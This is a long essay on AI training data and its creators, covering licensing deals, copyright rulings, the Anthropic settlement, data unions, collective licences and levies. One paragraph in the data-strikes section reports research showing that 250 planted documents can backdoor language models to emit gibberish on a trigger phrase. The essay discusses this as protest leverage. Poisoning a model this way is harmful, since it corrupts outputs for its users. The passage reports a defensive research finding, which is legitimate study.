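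Even perfect unlearning removes only what a model learned from one source. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained their model without the sentences that supported certain facts, it still got nearly as many of those facts right. So the patient could have her scan removed from a diagnostic model, and the model would still predict her illness using what it learned from everyone else's scans.

Companies can also block particular outputs. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal, when he had helped expose the crime. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write his name. The block prevented the false statement, but it also kept ChatGPT from writing about anyone else named Brian Hood.

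Regulators occasionally order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition software it had developed with its users' photos. That is a powerful penalty, but no user could have demanded it alone.

Deletion is still worthwhile for someone who acts early enough, because it keeps her record out of the next model and out of any later leak of the company's files.

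### Selling a licence

Large right-holders, such as News Corp and HarperCollins, have done best from licences. In 2025 the New York Times also agreed to let Amazon use its articles for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Owning the copyright let the Times choose its customers as well as its price, and it was suing OpenAI at the time.

The people who wrote the material often have no such choice. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected to earn more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024. Some scholars learned from the news that their publisher was selling access to their work under contracts they had signed years before.

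The cost of making a deal also stops companies from negotiating with very small sellers. Suppose it takes $100 of staff time to agree a licence and send the money. That is 2 percent of a $5,000 book licence. On Kandpal and Raffel's assumptions, a plumber's 100-word answer would cost 21 cents to write, and the $100 is nearly 500 times that.

Some apps avoid this by offering everyone the same contract. Neon, an American app, paid people to let it record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. It advertised 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users, and up to $30 a day for calls to other people. Thirty cents a minute is $18 an hour, more than twice the federal minimum wage. In September 2025 Neon became one of the most downloaded iPhone apps in the United States. It went offline after TechCrunch reporters found that its users could access each other's phone numbers,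 recordings and transcripts.

Video can pay better. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying video makers $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage. These sellers have bargaining power because no crawler has copied their recordings yet.

The apps also raise the problem of data externalities. Neon said it recorded only its own user's side of a call unless both people had the app. But half of a conversation about a sister's divorce can reveal a lot about the sister, who hasn't consented and isn't paid.

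### Paid for data, losing customers

Payment can raise creators' income and still leave them with fewer customers, as in the model by Luo and colleagues.

A hypothetical platform sells pictures by two illustrators to 100 customers. The customers are lined up by taste, with one illustrator's style at each end. A picture by the stronger illustrator is worth $80 to a customer at her end of the line and $1 less for each step away from it. The weaker illustrator's pictures are worth $60 at her end and lose value in the same way. The platform trains an AI on both illustrators' work, and the AI fits every customer's taste exactly, so its pictures are worth $70 to anyone. Each illustrator receives half of what her own pictures earn. The weaker one needs $250 to cover her costs, and if she leaves, the platform loses her data.

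The platform then does best with these prices:

| | Before AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | $35 | $50 | $75 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $70 | $70 |
| Weaker illustrator's sales | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger illustrator's sales | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| AI sales | – | 60 | 95 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $438 | $250 | $1,663 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $788 | $750 | $1,850 |
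| Platform's income after paying illustrators | $1,225 | $5,200 | $3,513 |

If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to keep the weaker illustrator's sales at ten or more, or she will leave. If the law makes it share half of its AI revenue equally between the two illustrators, she earns enough from her data to stay, however little she sells. The platform can then charge $75 for an illustrator's picture, which is more than hers is worth to any customer, and send her customers to the AI.

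Both illustrators are much better off financially. Neither gains by opting out of training, since she would lose her share of the AI revenue without winning back customers. The platform would not choose this arrangement in the example, because it earns more when it pays nothing for data. Customers' total surplus (what the pictures are worth to them minus what they pay) falls from $500 to about $13. If the AI improved until its pictures were worth $80, it would make all 100 sales and each illustrator would receive $2,000, all of it for data.

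This outcome should please an illustrator who sees data as labour and wants wages for it, but one who took up the work so that people would buy and enjoy her pictures has lost that, even though she is richer.

The large payments in the model depend on assuming that the platform's AI earns nothing without these illustrators' work, and that an illustrator who leaves takes her data with her. Both assumptions often fail. Luo and colleagues are thinking of an illustrator whose training licence expires or who stops supplying new pictures. But if the platform can keep an AI already trained on her work, and unlearning works as badly as the tests suggest, her threat to leave is much weaker.

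### Fair use in American courts

Contributors who never got an offer can sue. Most of the large cases are in the United States, which has no equivalent of Article 4. American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted work without permission, and judges decide what is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training is transformative, meaning it puts the work to a new purpose.

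Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but they disagreed about whether copyright protects authors from competition with AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup thought it does not, and compared the authors' fear to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison. He thought that large numbers of machine-made books could dilute the market for human ones, and that AI companies would often lose for this reason. Meta won because the authors had offered hardly any evidence of such harm.

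The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search engine. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the engine, taking many of the questions in them from summaries that Thomson Reuters had written for its own service, Westlaw. On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross used Westlaw's material to compete with Westlaw.

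The search engine only returned passages from existing judgments, so it was not generative AI. Chatbot makers can argue that a chatbot does something quite different from a novel. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in chatbot cases almost immediately.

Sag (2025) explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial judge in the Ross case had also counted harm to the market for training data itself. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such lost licence fees. Counting them can look circular, because an author loses a fee only if the company needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. But companies now buy these licences regularly, so an author who misses a sale has suffered a real loss.

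The next big decision will come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of cases that includes the New York Times and Authors Guild suits against OpenAI. Both sides have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. News publishers are claiming rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI replied that its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000 (PayAuthors, 2026, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*). Showing that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles helps OpenAI, but the publishers also object to OpenAI copying their work to train it.

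Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 briefs from outsiders, and the split is not simply between creators and technology companies. The Authors Alliance and the American Library Association support OpenAI, while Samuelson joined a brief that supports neither side. If OpenAI wins, publishers could still sell it convenient access to new articles, but they would lose much of their power to refuse the use of their work for training.

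### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to authors so far was for piracy. Alsup found that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). For about 482,000 books, Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion.

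Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. The first instalment, due in late November, was $2,203.56 a book, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). By default, a novelist and her publisher split this equally, so she would get about $1,100 at first.

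The sum is a poor guide to what a book is worth as training data. The high penalty for piracy makes it 20 times the $150 that Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for writing a novel. A company that buys a second-hand copy and scans it may owe the author nothing. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* mentions that Anthropic has done this too.

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* reports that about three million were duplicates, 2.5 million were in languages other than English and mostly unregistered, and many of the remaining 1.5 million were unregistered or registered too late.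 About one in eight distinct works qualified.

According to the Authors Guild, translators who had worked for a flat fee also got nothing, and people with a story in an anthology probably got nothing either. A Hungarian novelist might have suffered the same loss as an American one but received no money because she had never registered her book with the US Copyright Office.

A later class action may exclude even more people. In *Elsevier v. Meta*, which five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow filed in May 2026, the proposed class leaves out books whose only identification number is from Amazon. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* objects that this would exclude many self-published authors who did register their work.

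The settlement enforced individual rights collectively. Three authors sued on behalf of everyone in the class, and the deal bound each member who had not opted out by 9 February 2026. The lawyers therefore treated an author's silence as agreement, much as Article 4 does. This was easier to justify than an AI company doing the same, because a judge reviewed the terms and very few authors could afford to sue alone over $3,000. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and that the lawyers were getting too much.

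Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files. This does nothing to the weights of any model that learned from them.

### Copies inside the model

European judges have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT could recite the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost exactly, so the court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of them. It also held that Article 4 did not cover these copies, because storing a song goes further than analysing it. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering an appeal.

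A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The judge found that the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures, so the model was not an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. Getty later got permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

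These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because tests on memorised books showed that some models can reproduce some works, while nobody had shown that Stability's model could reproduce Getty's pictures. But the result is rather arbitrary for individuals. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on thousands of web pages has a good chance of proving that a model memorised them, while an obscure poet whose work influenced the model on the same legal footing may have no evidence.

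The Like Company case may give publishers a further claim, against chatbots that look up news articles while they answer. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes what Szpunar sees as the two main ways to infringe: giving an answer that lets people skip the article, and scraping past a paywall. Anyone would still be free to use the facts in an article.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the advice assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. If he is correct, a publisher with a new right may license it to Google on poor terms, because it depends on Google for readers. Viljoen saw the same weakness in giving individuals title to their data.

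### Small developers and people in other people's texts

A woman whose former husband writes about her in a memoir or forum post has no copyright in the text. She can't license it, and she gets nothing if he receives a settlement. In Europe she can object to the use of her personal data or ask a company to delete it, but first she has to find out that the text exists and that the company has it. If the company's model produces false statements about her, the company may do no more than filter her name.

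Her interests can also conflict with the author's. He may want to sell the memoir for training, while she may want nobody to train on it. Under individual ownership, copyright law favours him and only data protection law might favour her, but neither was designed to settle a dispute between them.

Small developers would find it harder than large companies to comply with AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the bill in June 2026 in an article that Techdirt republished. He points out that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and that someone may post a poem on a forum without saying whether it is registered. Unlike Google, a volunteer adapting an existing model in her spare time could not hire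 a compliance department.

This is a fair criticism of the bill, but it doesn't show that small developers should be free to ignore contributors. Lawmakers could exempt developers below a certain size, create the missing register, or charge a levy that removes the need to search for owners. Small developers could also train only on material whose owners have already agreed. They would then have far less data than the large companies, which could go on selling models trained before anyone had to ask for consent.

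## Pooling individual rights: unions, trusts, collective licences and levies

Individual rights are expensive to exercise. Few novelists can afford to sue an AI company alone, and licensing a plumber's answer about boilers would cost far more than the answer is worth. One solution is for individuals to keep their rights but have an organisation exercise them, much as a trade union bargains over wages without owning its members' labour. This gives individuals more bargaining power, though they lose some control over how their rights are used.

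### Unions, cooperatives and trusts

A data union bargains for people who keep their own data. Its members elect negotiators, vote on the deal and can withhold their data together if the offer is poor. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation that holds or licenses the data, usually with one vote each. Its directors must look after the cooperative as a whole, so they may act against a particular member's wishes. In a data trust, trustees make the decisions and the beneficiaries usually have no vote. The trustees owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, and beneficiaries can sue disloyal trustees.

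Suppose an insurer offers a million dollars for the lung scans of 10,000 patients, or $100 per patient. A union would push for more and put the result to a vote. A cooperative could accept by majority vote, even if a minority feared higher premiums. Trustees would have to decide whether the sale was good for the patients, and might have to refuse an offer that most patients wanted. A trust therefore suits people who want protection but don't have time to attend meetings.

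Trusts are legally difficult because trustees need property to hold, and English law does not clearly treat data as property. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, ran three data trust pilots in 2018 and 2019, and its legal advisers concluded that trust law was a poor fit. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence have proposed that trustees instead hold people's rights over their data, such as the right to have it deleted.

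Most existing organisations are small. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores members' health data and lets each member choose which studies may use it, but does not pay them. The Good Data, a British cooperative that sold its members' browsing data and gave the proceeds to good causes, has dissolved. Money is an obvious difficulty, because if a cooperative earned as much per member as Reddit earns from licensing per daily user, it would have about $1.27 per member a year to cover its costs and pay its members.

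Ordinary trade unions have done better. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites the Hollywood strikes of 2023 as a case where people whose work and likenesses serve as data organised and won. Actors gained a right to consent and payment when studios make digital replicas of them. Screenwriters gained limits on the use of AI to write scripts, but their union only reserved the right to argue that training AI on their work was forbidden. Both unions had power because refusing to work stopped production, which objecting to the use of old scripts would not have done.

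*Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026) describes a data-sharing platform launched in November 2025 by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. It grew out of Common Voice, a project for which more than half a million volunteers have recorded speech in hundreds of languages. Some contributing communities began to ask who benefits when AI companies use open datasets. The platform lets them share data openly, require credit, restrict use to research or to certain places, or ask for payment. For example, a language community could let schools use its recordings for free and charge everybody else.

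The Mozilla Data Collective works more like a marketplace than a union. Each community sets its own terms, so two communities with similar recordings could undercut each other.

### Data strikes and gifts to rivals

These organisations can put little pressure on a company unless it needs their members' data. Vincent and colleagues call the influence that people gain from this need "data leverage". People can use it by withholding, deleting or corrupting data, or by giving it to a competitor.

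Many people seem willing to stop or change their use of a company's technology in protest. In one survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, half of the respondents were interested in doing so, and 30 percent already were. But people can stop using a service without withdrawing their data. Only a minority of the people who deleted the dating app Grindr from their phones tried to close their accounts or remove their information.

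The number of people who have to join depends on how quickly a model improves with more data. Suppose a film recommender with a million users has an error rate of 5 percent, and that the rate halves whenever the recommender gets ten times as much data. If 100,000 users leave at random, the rate rises only to about 5.2 percent. If 500,000 leave, it rises to 6.2 percent. 900,000 would have to leave for the rate to double.

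Now suppose the same 100,000 users give copies of their data to a small rival that had only 10,000 users. The rival's error rate falls from 20 percent to about 9.7 percent. The large company's recommendations are hardly any worse, but it has a much stronger competitor. Since data is nonrival, the donors can do this without leaving the large company.

Simulations give similar results. In 2021 Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht found that data from about a fifth of users could often give a rival most of the improvement it would have got from all users' data. Strikers can also achieve more by choosing a target, such as recommendations for horror films, or by recruiting heavy users, whose data matters more. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies deletion requests chosen to damage a model as much as possible. That damage is an upper limit on what strikers could achieve,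 because in practice they don't know which records to delete for the greatest effect.

In something like an uncoordinated strike, so many websites barred AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024 that at least 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used public collection, became off limits. For the best-maintained and most important sources, the figure was at least 28 percent. Companies still had their older copies, and models kept improving.

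Patients in England had more success in 2021, when more than a million of them opted out of sharing their family doctors' records in a single month and the government put its plan for a national database on hold. Fewer than one person in fifty had opted out that month, far too few to make the data statistically unreliable. But ministers needed the public's trust, whereas an AI company can scrape the web without it.

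Corrupting data takes far fewer people. In 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes showed that 250 planted documents could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever their input contained a certain phrase. One determined person could write that many. But the attack had no effect without the phrase, so it would be a weak threat in a negotiation. Sabotage also harms a model's users and may be illegal, which makes it an awkward tactic for an organisation seeking a contract.

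*Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) extends the idea of giving data to a company's rival to cover chatbots. Members of a community pool the step-by-step reasoning that a model has produced for them and use it to train another model. Many AI companies' terms forbid using their models' output to build a competitor, so members might need the company's permission to contribute their own conversations.

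### Bargaining, antitrust and free riders

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form large organisations to negotiate with AI companies. The organisations would ask for payment, limits on how companies use the data, and reports on what they did with it.

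Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero however much it cost to produce. Copyright and the difficulty of extracting useful information from many documents have kept the price up. AI makes that extraction easy, and copyright doesn't protect the extracted facts. They expect that, without organised sellers, a few rich companies will capture most of the value and people will produce less new information.

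They doubt that regulation could do the job instead, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. The same influence could defeat their own plan, which needs governments to relax antitrust law.

Antitrust law is an obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree on prices. American employees may bargain together under an exemption, but a freelance illustrator counts as a business, and a group of illustrators who all refuse to license below $500 may be an illegal cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want competition authorities to issue "safe harbor" rules for such groups. Farming provides a precedent, because Congress has let American farmers market their crops jointly since 1922.

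In the United States, songwriters' societies sell a single licence for their whole catalogue. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that this was not automatically illegal under antitrust law, partly because members could still license their songs themselves. But that freedom makes it harder for members to withhold their songs together, because a company can approach them one at a time.

Free-riding also weakens a union. Suppose a thousand novelists refuse to license their books until a company offers $1,000 each. A novelist who stays outside can license hers for $500 in the meantime, and if the union wins she can ask for $1,000 next time without having paid any dues. Each novelist is therefore better off outside, whatever the others do. Vincent, Prewitt and Li mention free-riding only briefly. One remedy would be a pledge that takes effect only once, say, 70 percent of thriller writers have signed,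 so that nobody gives up a fee for a strike that never happens.

Giving work away out of generosity can have the same effect as free-riding. A plumber who publishes a free boiler guide because he believes in open knowledge makes other plumbers' guides harder to sell. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* acknowledges this tension and suggests that communities remain free to publish openly but keep clear records of what is already open, so that sellers don't overestimate what they have.

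The newsletter also argues that AI companies could become allies of data creators, because competitors train cheaper models on the companies' output. In its example, which uses invented numbers, an American company risks losing $5 billion in contracts to such a competitor. Rules that prevented this but made the company pay $3 billion for its own training data would leave it $2 billion better off. The company would prefer rules that protected its output without making it pay for training data, so lawmakers would have to refuse it that exemption.

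### From voluntary to compulsory licences

A collective licence avoids the need for thousands of separate negotiations. Schemes differ mainly in who can say no:

| Scheme | Whose work it covers | Can a creator refuse? | Can an AI company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Members only | Yes, by not joining | Yes |
| Extended collective licence | Everyone in a category, including non-members | Yes, by opting out | Yes |
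| India's proposed mandatory licence | All works the company can lawfully access | No | No, once it earns money from the model |
| Open Future's proposed levy | All publicly available content | Only by restricting access to the work | No, if it sells access in the EU |

Voluntary licences for AI already exist. The Swedish music society STIM announced one in September 2025, and the Copyright Clearance Center offers one in the United States. In Britain, three organisations for authors and publishers planned a licence for books, journals and magazines that covers both training and looking up texts to answer questions, according to Mondaq's *UK's Collective Licensing Initiative Aims to Harmonize AI and Copyright Law*. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that the British publishers' body keeps only a little over 5 percent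 of the money it handles and also lets members make their own deals.

The weakness of these schemes is their limited coverage. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part article on the options in Europe, points out that a voluntary licence covers only people who have heard of it and signed up. Everyone else can still sue a developer that buys the licence. A 2025 survey of EU governments found that collective licences for AI training were still rare.

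An extended collective licence also covers creators who don't belong to the society that negotiates it. For example, a society that represents most illustrators negotiates a price, and the law applies the deal to all illustrators except those who opt out. Sweden developed the idea in the early 1960s. Queen Mary University of London's *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024) sums up the history this way: "First came the organisations, then the agreements, and after that the regulation." No such organisations exist yet for the writers of most web content, such as people who answer questions about boilers.

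Spain published a draft decree for an AI licence of this kind in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using the work of anyone who opted out, but did not explain how to do this with a model already on sale. Wolters Kluwer also notes that no single country can override the EU's opt-out rule, so a national licence would apply only to authors who had already opted out of free training, and those who wanted no training at all would have to opt out a second time.

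American authors and publishers tried to create an extended licence through a lawsuit. After they sued Google for scanning library books, the two sides agreed in 2008 that Google could sell access to every book whose copyright owner didn't object. *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reports that Google would pay $60 a book at the start, then 63 percent of the revenue to a registry for copyright owners. A judge rejected the settlement, and courts later held that Google's scanning and search results were fair use, so Google owed the authors nothing.

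A December 2025 working paper from India's industry department goes further, proposing a mandatory licence that would let companies train on any work they can lawfully access. Companies would pay a share of their revenue to registered right-holders through their collecting societies, and authors could not refuse. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that this leaves out Wikipedia and other parts of the shared stock of information that models depend on.

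The case for compulsory licensing is mostly about scale. Sag argues in ProMarket that licensing cannot supply datasets of trillions of tokens, and he therefore defends fair use. Another ProMarket article responds to the same difficulty by arguing that if only a few large companies can afford private deals, the law should set standard terms for everyone.

### Open Future's levy

In March 2026 the head of Mistral, France's leading AI developer, called for a levy on AI companies to fund European culture. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports the objection that general arts funding does not pay the people whose work the models used. Earlier that month, the European Parliament had called for fair remuneration through voluntary collective licences and rejected a global licence in return for a flat fee.

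The European Commission then opened a consultation on copyright, which The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) describes. Open Future, a European think tank, answered with a more detailed plan. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published on 10 November, would work like this:

1. A company owes the levy when it sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content. It makes no difference where the company is based or where it trained the model.
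2. It pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund.
3. In return, authors can no longer opt out of training on publicly available content. Content behind a paywall or other barrier stays outside the scheme, so its owners can still license it or refuse.
4. The larger part of the fund goes to creators and right-holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. They cannot sign away their claim.
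5. A fixed share goes to those who look after public content, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

The levy exempts research. It also exempts developing and releasing an open-source model, until somebody supplies the model commercially. It does not cover looking up articles to answer a question, so a news publisher could still charge for that separately.

The proposal does not settle the rate or the shares. Suppose the rate is 3 percent and companies earn €10 billion a year from selling model access in the EU. The fund would receive €300 million. If a quarter went to libraries and other stewards, creators and right-holders would have €225 million. If five million of them split it equally, each would receive €45 before costs.

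Open Future consulted Mistral and another European developer, Black Forest Labs, but takes sole responsibility for the plan. Mistral has a stake in the outcome. Although a company that sells mostly in Europe would pay the levy on a larger share of its income than an American rival would, it would no longer have to check millions of opt-outs or risk a lawsuit over them. A small company could also afford a percentage of its revenue much more easily than the upfront fees that News Corp can charge.

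Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* favours a levy and compares it with the voluntary scheme behind GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. The developers promised news publishers half of the model's licence revenue, but it performs poorly against its competitors, so that share may be worth almost nothing. The Dutch authors' union also says it is unclear whether journalists will get any of the money. A levy would draw on the revenue of the most successful models too, including those whose owners would never volunteer, but authors would give up the right to refuse the use of their work.

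Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports a levy that pays into a general fund for open information, with no right to payment for individual creators. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes compulsory payment in Britain, with audits and conditions for selling AI there. The Creative Commons levy would be the cheapest scheme to run, because nobody has to work out what each author is owed, but it is also the furthest from treating ownership as an individual right.

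### Dividing the money

Samuelson is sceptical about all of these schemes. Her 2026 article in *PNAS* assesses whether collective licensing of training data is feasible. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarises the article as arguing that large publishers may negotiate licences successfully, but that transaction costs for individual authors are prohibitive without some intervention. Samuelson also considers payments required by statute and levies on commercial use, which raise difficult economic and practical questions.

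Her slides list many of the obstacles. Ownership records for web content are incomplete. Authors and publishers disagree about who holds the training rights under old contracts. Outside music, few societies could handle the payments, and nobody knows how much each input adds to a model's value. Samuelson expects that transaction costs "would likely swamp payouts". She also warns that established AI companies might welcome a duty to buy licences, since it would keep out newcomers.

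Under a levy on revenue, developers don't have to find authors, and a start-up with no sales owes nothing. But the fund that distributes the money still has to identify the authors.

The fund would then need a formula for dividing the money. Sag argues that a body like ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, cannot work for AI because nobody can reliably trace which works a model used. Radio stations, by contrast, can list the songs they play. A fund for AI would have to base payments on something other than use, and each alternative has faults. Payment by the word would give a forum user who has posted a million words ten times as much as a novelist who has written a 100,000-word book. Equal payments per work would encourage people to register thousands of machine-generated poems. Payment by popularity would send most of the money to people who are already doing well.

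Rough payment formulas can still be acceptable. Britain pays authors when libraries lend their books and caps each author's payment at £6,600 a year, so bestselling writers can't take most of the fund. Loans are a crude measure of a book's worth, but authors value the scheme. An AI fund could use similar proxies and caps if everyone understood that the payments were a fair share of a pool and not a measurement of influence.

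Governments also have to choose what a levy applies to, and companies will try to avoid it. In 1992 the United States put a levy on digital audio recorders and blank media to compensate the music industry for home copying. The computer industry got hard drives excluded, people copied music onto those instead, and the levy became nearly irrelevant. An AI company could similarly try to avoid a levy by giving its chatbot away and earning money from advertising, or by bundling it with office software. Open Future does not say how to count model access that nobody buys separately.

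### Publishers, amateurs and people who refuse

Large right-holders may also take most of the fund's payouts. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports on a paper by the legal scholar Elena Izyumenko. AI payments go to whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher, record label or film studio, even though politicians defend them as a human right of creators. The human rights treaty Izyumenko relies on protects authors' interests. She considers a general levy for culture and a right to payment that stays with each creator, and finds weaknesses in both.

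In science, too, a collective licence for journals would mostly pay publishers, because, as *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* notes, researchers seldom receive any direct financial return from their papers.

VG Wort, the German writers' collecting society, used to give publishers a fixed share, up to half, of the money from levies on copying machines. An author sued, and in 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the society had no right to do this. The EU later changed the law to let publishers share in such payments again. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors is meant to prevent a repeat. Authors cannot sign it away, so a publisher can't demand it in a contract. The publisher could still offer a smaller advance, on the grounds that the author will get money from the fund.

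The plumber probably owns the copyright in his answer, so he might also have a claim on the fund. But he would have to know about it and join a society that had never dealt with anyone like him. VG Wort shows that societies can pay amateurs. It counts visits to web pages and pays authors whose texts attract enough readers, but the texts must have at least 1,800 characters, about three times the length of his answer. Without a minimum like this, the fund would spend more on sending payments than the payments were worth. A share for the stewards of public content would help Wikipedia and its readers, but not someone who had posted on a commercial forum.

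Some creators want to refuse AI training at any price. Under Open Future's plan, a poet who objects to AI can protect new poems only by putting them behind a barrier, which also shuts out readers she wanted to reach. A news company loses much less, because it already has a paywall. The plan would therefore take the opt-out away from people who give their work away, who benefit from it most.

International law may support the poet. The main copyright treaties let member countries limit authors' rights only in special cases, and only if the limit doesn't conflict with normal sales of the work or unreasonably harm authors. Wolters Kluwer argues that a compulsory licence narrow enough to meet this test would give developers too little legal certainty, while one broad enough to be useful would have difficulty meeting it. Payment makes the harm less unreasonable, but a licence is harder to justify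 if authors can't opt out.

Supporters of a levy can answer that the existing opt-out protects a poet badly anyway. That may be a good reason for her to trade it for €45 a year if she wants money, but if she doesn't, she loses a weak protection and gets nothing she wants. A better compromise would keep a central register where authors could refuse all companies at once, and would pay the fund's money only to those who hadn't refused. Developers would lose very little data if few authors registered, while a large number of refusals would be strong evidence that authors had not accepted the bargain.

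These licences and levies all rest on copyright, so they do little for the patient. She didn't author her scan, so no collecting society would owe her a payment for it. The same is true of drivers whose phones recorded their journeys. A scheme that paid patients or drivers would need a basis other than authorship.

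## Public ownership: shared datasets, citizen control and wealth funds

Public remedies don't depend on who made each piece of data, so they can include the patients and drivers whom copyright levies leave out. Communities and governments can build datasets that anyone may use, give citizens power over what AI companies do with data, or collect part of the companies' wealth for everyone. Most of these remedies would work even if the public didn't own the data.

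### Datasets that anyone may use

In June 2025 Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed. They used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, which performed about as well as the versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of that size. So a developer can train a reasonable small model using only such text. The strongest models are trained on much more text, including recent books and journalism, which are rarely openly licensed.

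An open licence sets out who may use a dataset, but someone still has to maintain it. LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German nonprofit that Kneschke later sued, lists more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that some of the links led to pictures of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a version with 2,236 links removed eight months later, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

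Garrido-Merchán contrasts LAION-5B with Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech. People who contribute to Common Voice know what they are recording and why, and other volunteers listen to the clips and reject bad ones. But the volunteers don't have much power over the shared resource they created, because Mozilla runs the project and the original licence lets anyone use the recordings without giving anything back.

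Of Ostrom's eight principles, five are mostly about keeping a shared resource in good condition. They translate fairly easily from fishing to data:

| Principle | In a fishery | In a shared dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People who take also contribute | Each crew helps to repair the harbour | Companies that download the data help to pay for hosting |
| Members monitor the resource | Crews keep an eye on each other's catches | Reviewers check where texts came from |
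| Penalties start small | A warning, then a fine, then a ban | A warning, then slower downloads, then no new versions |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | A harbour committee hears complaints | A panel decides within weeks whether to remove a text |
| Governments accept the group's rules | Police help to keep outsiders away | Courts enforce the group's licence |

Garrido-Merchán uses the eight principles to classify five kinds of shared AI resources: data, computers, models, energy, and knowledge such as benchmarks. In this classification, data is the best governed resource and graduated penalties are the least developed principle. Most projects have no penalty milder than exclusion, and even exclusion is impossible when anyone can download the dataset. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the literature, and the paper does not present them as measurements.

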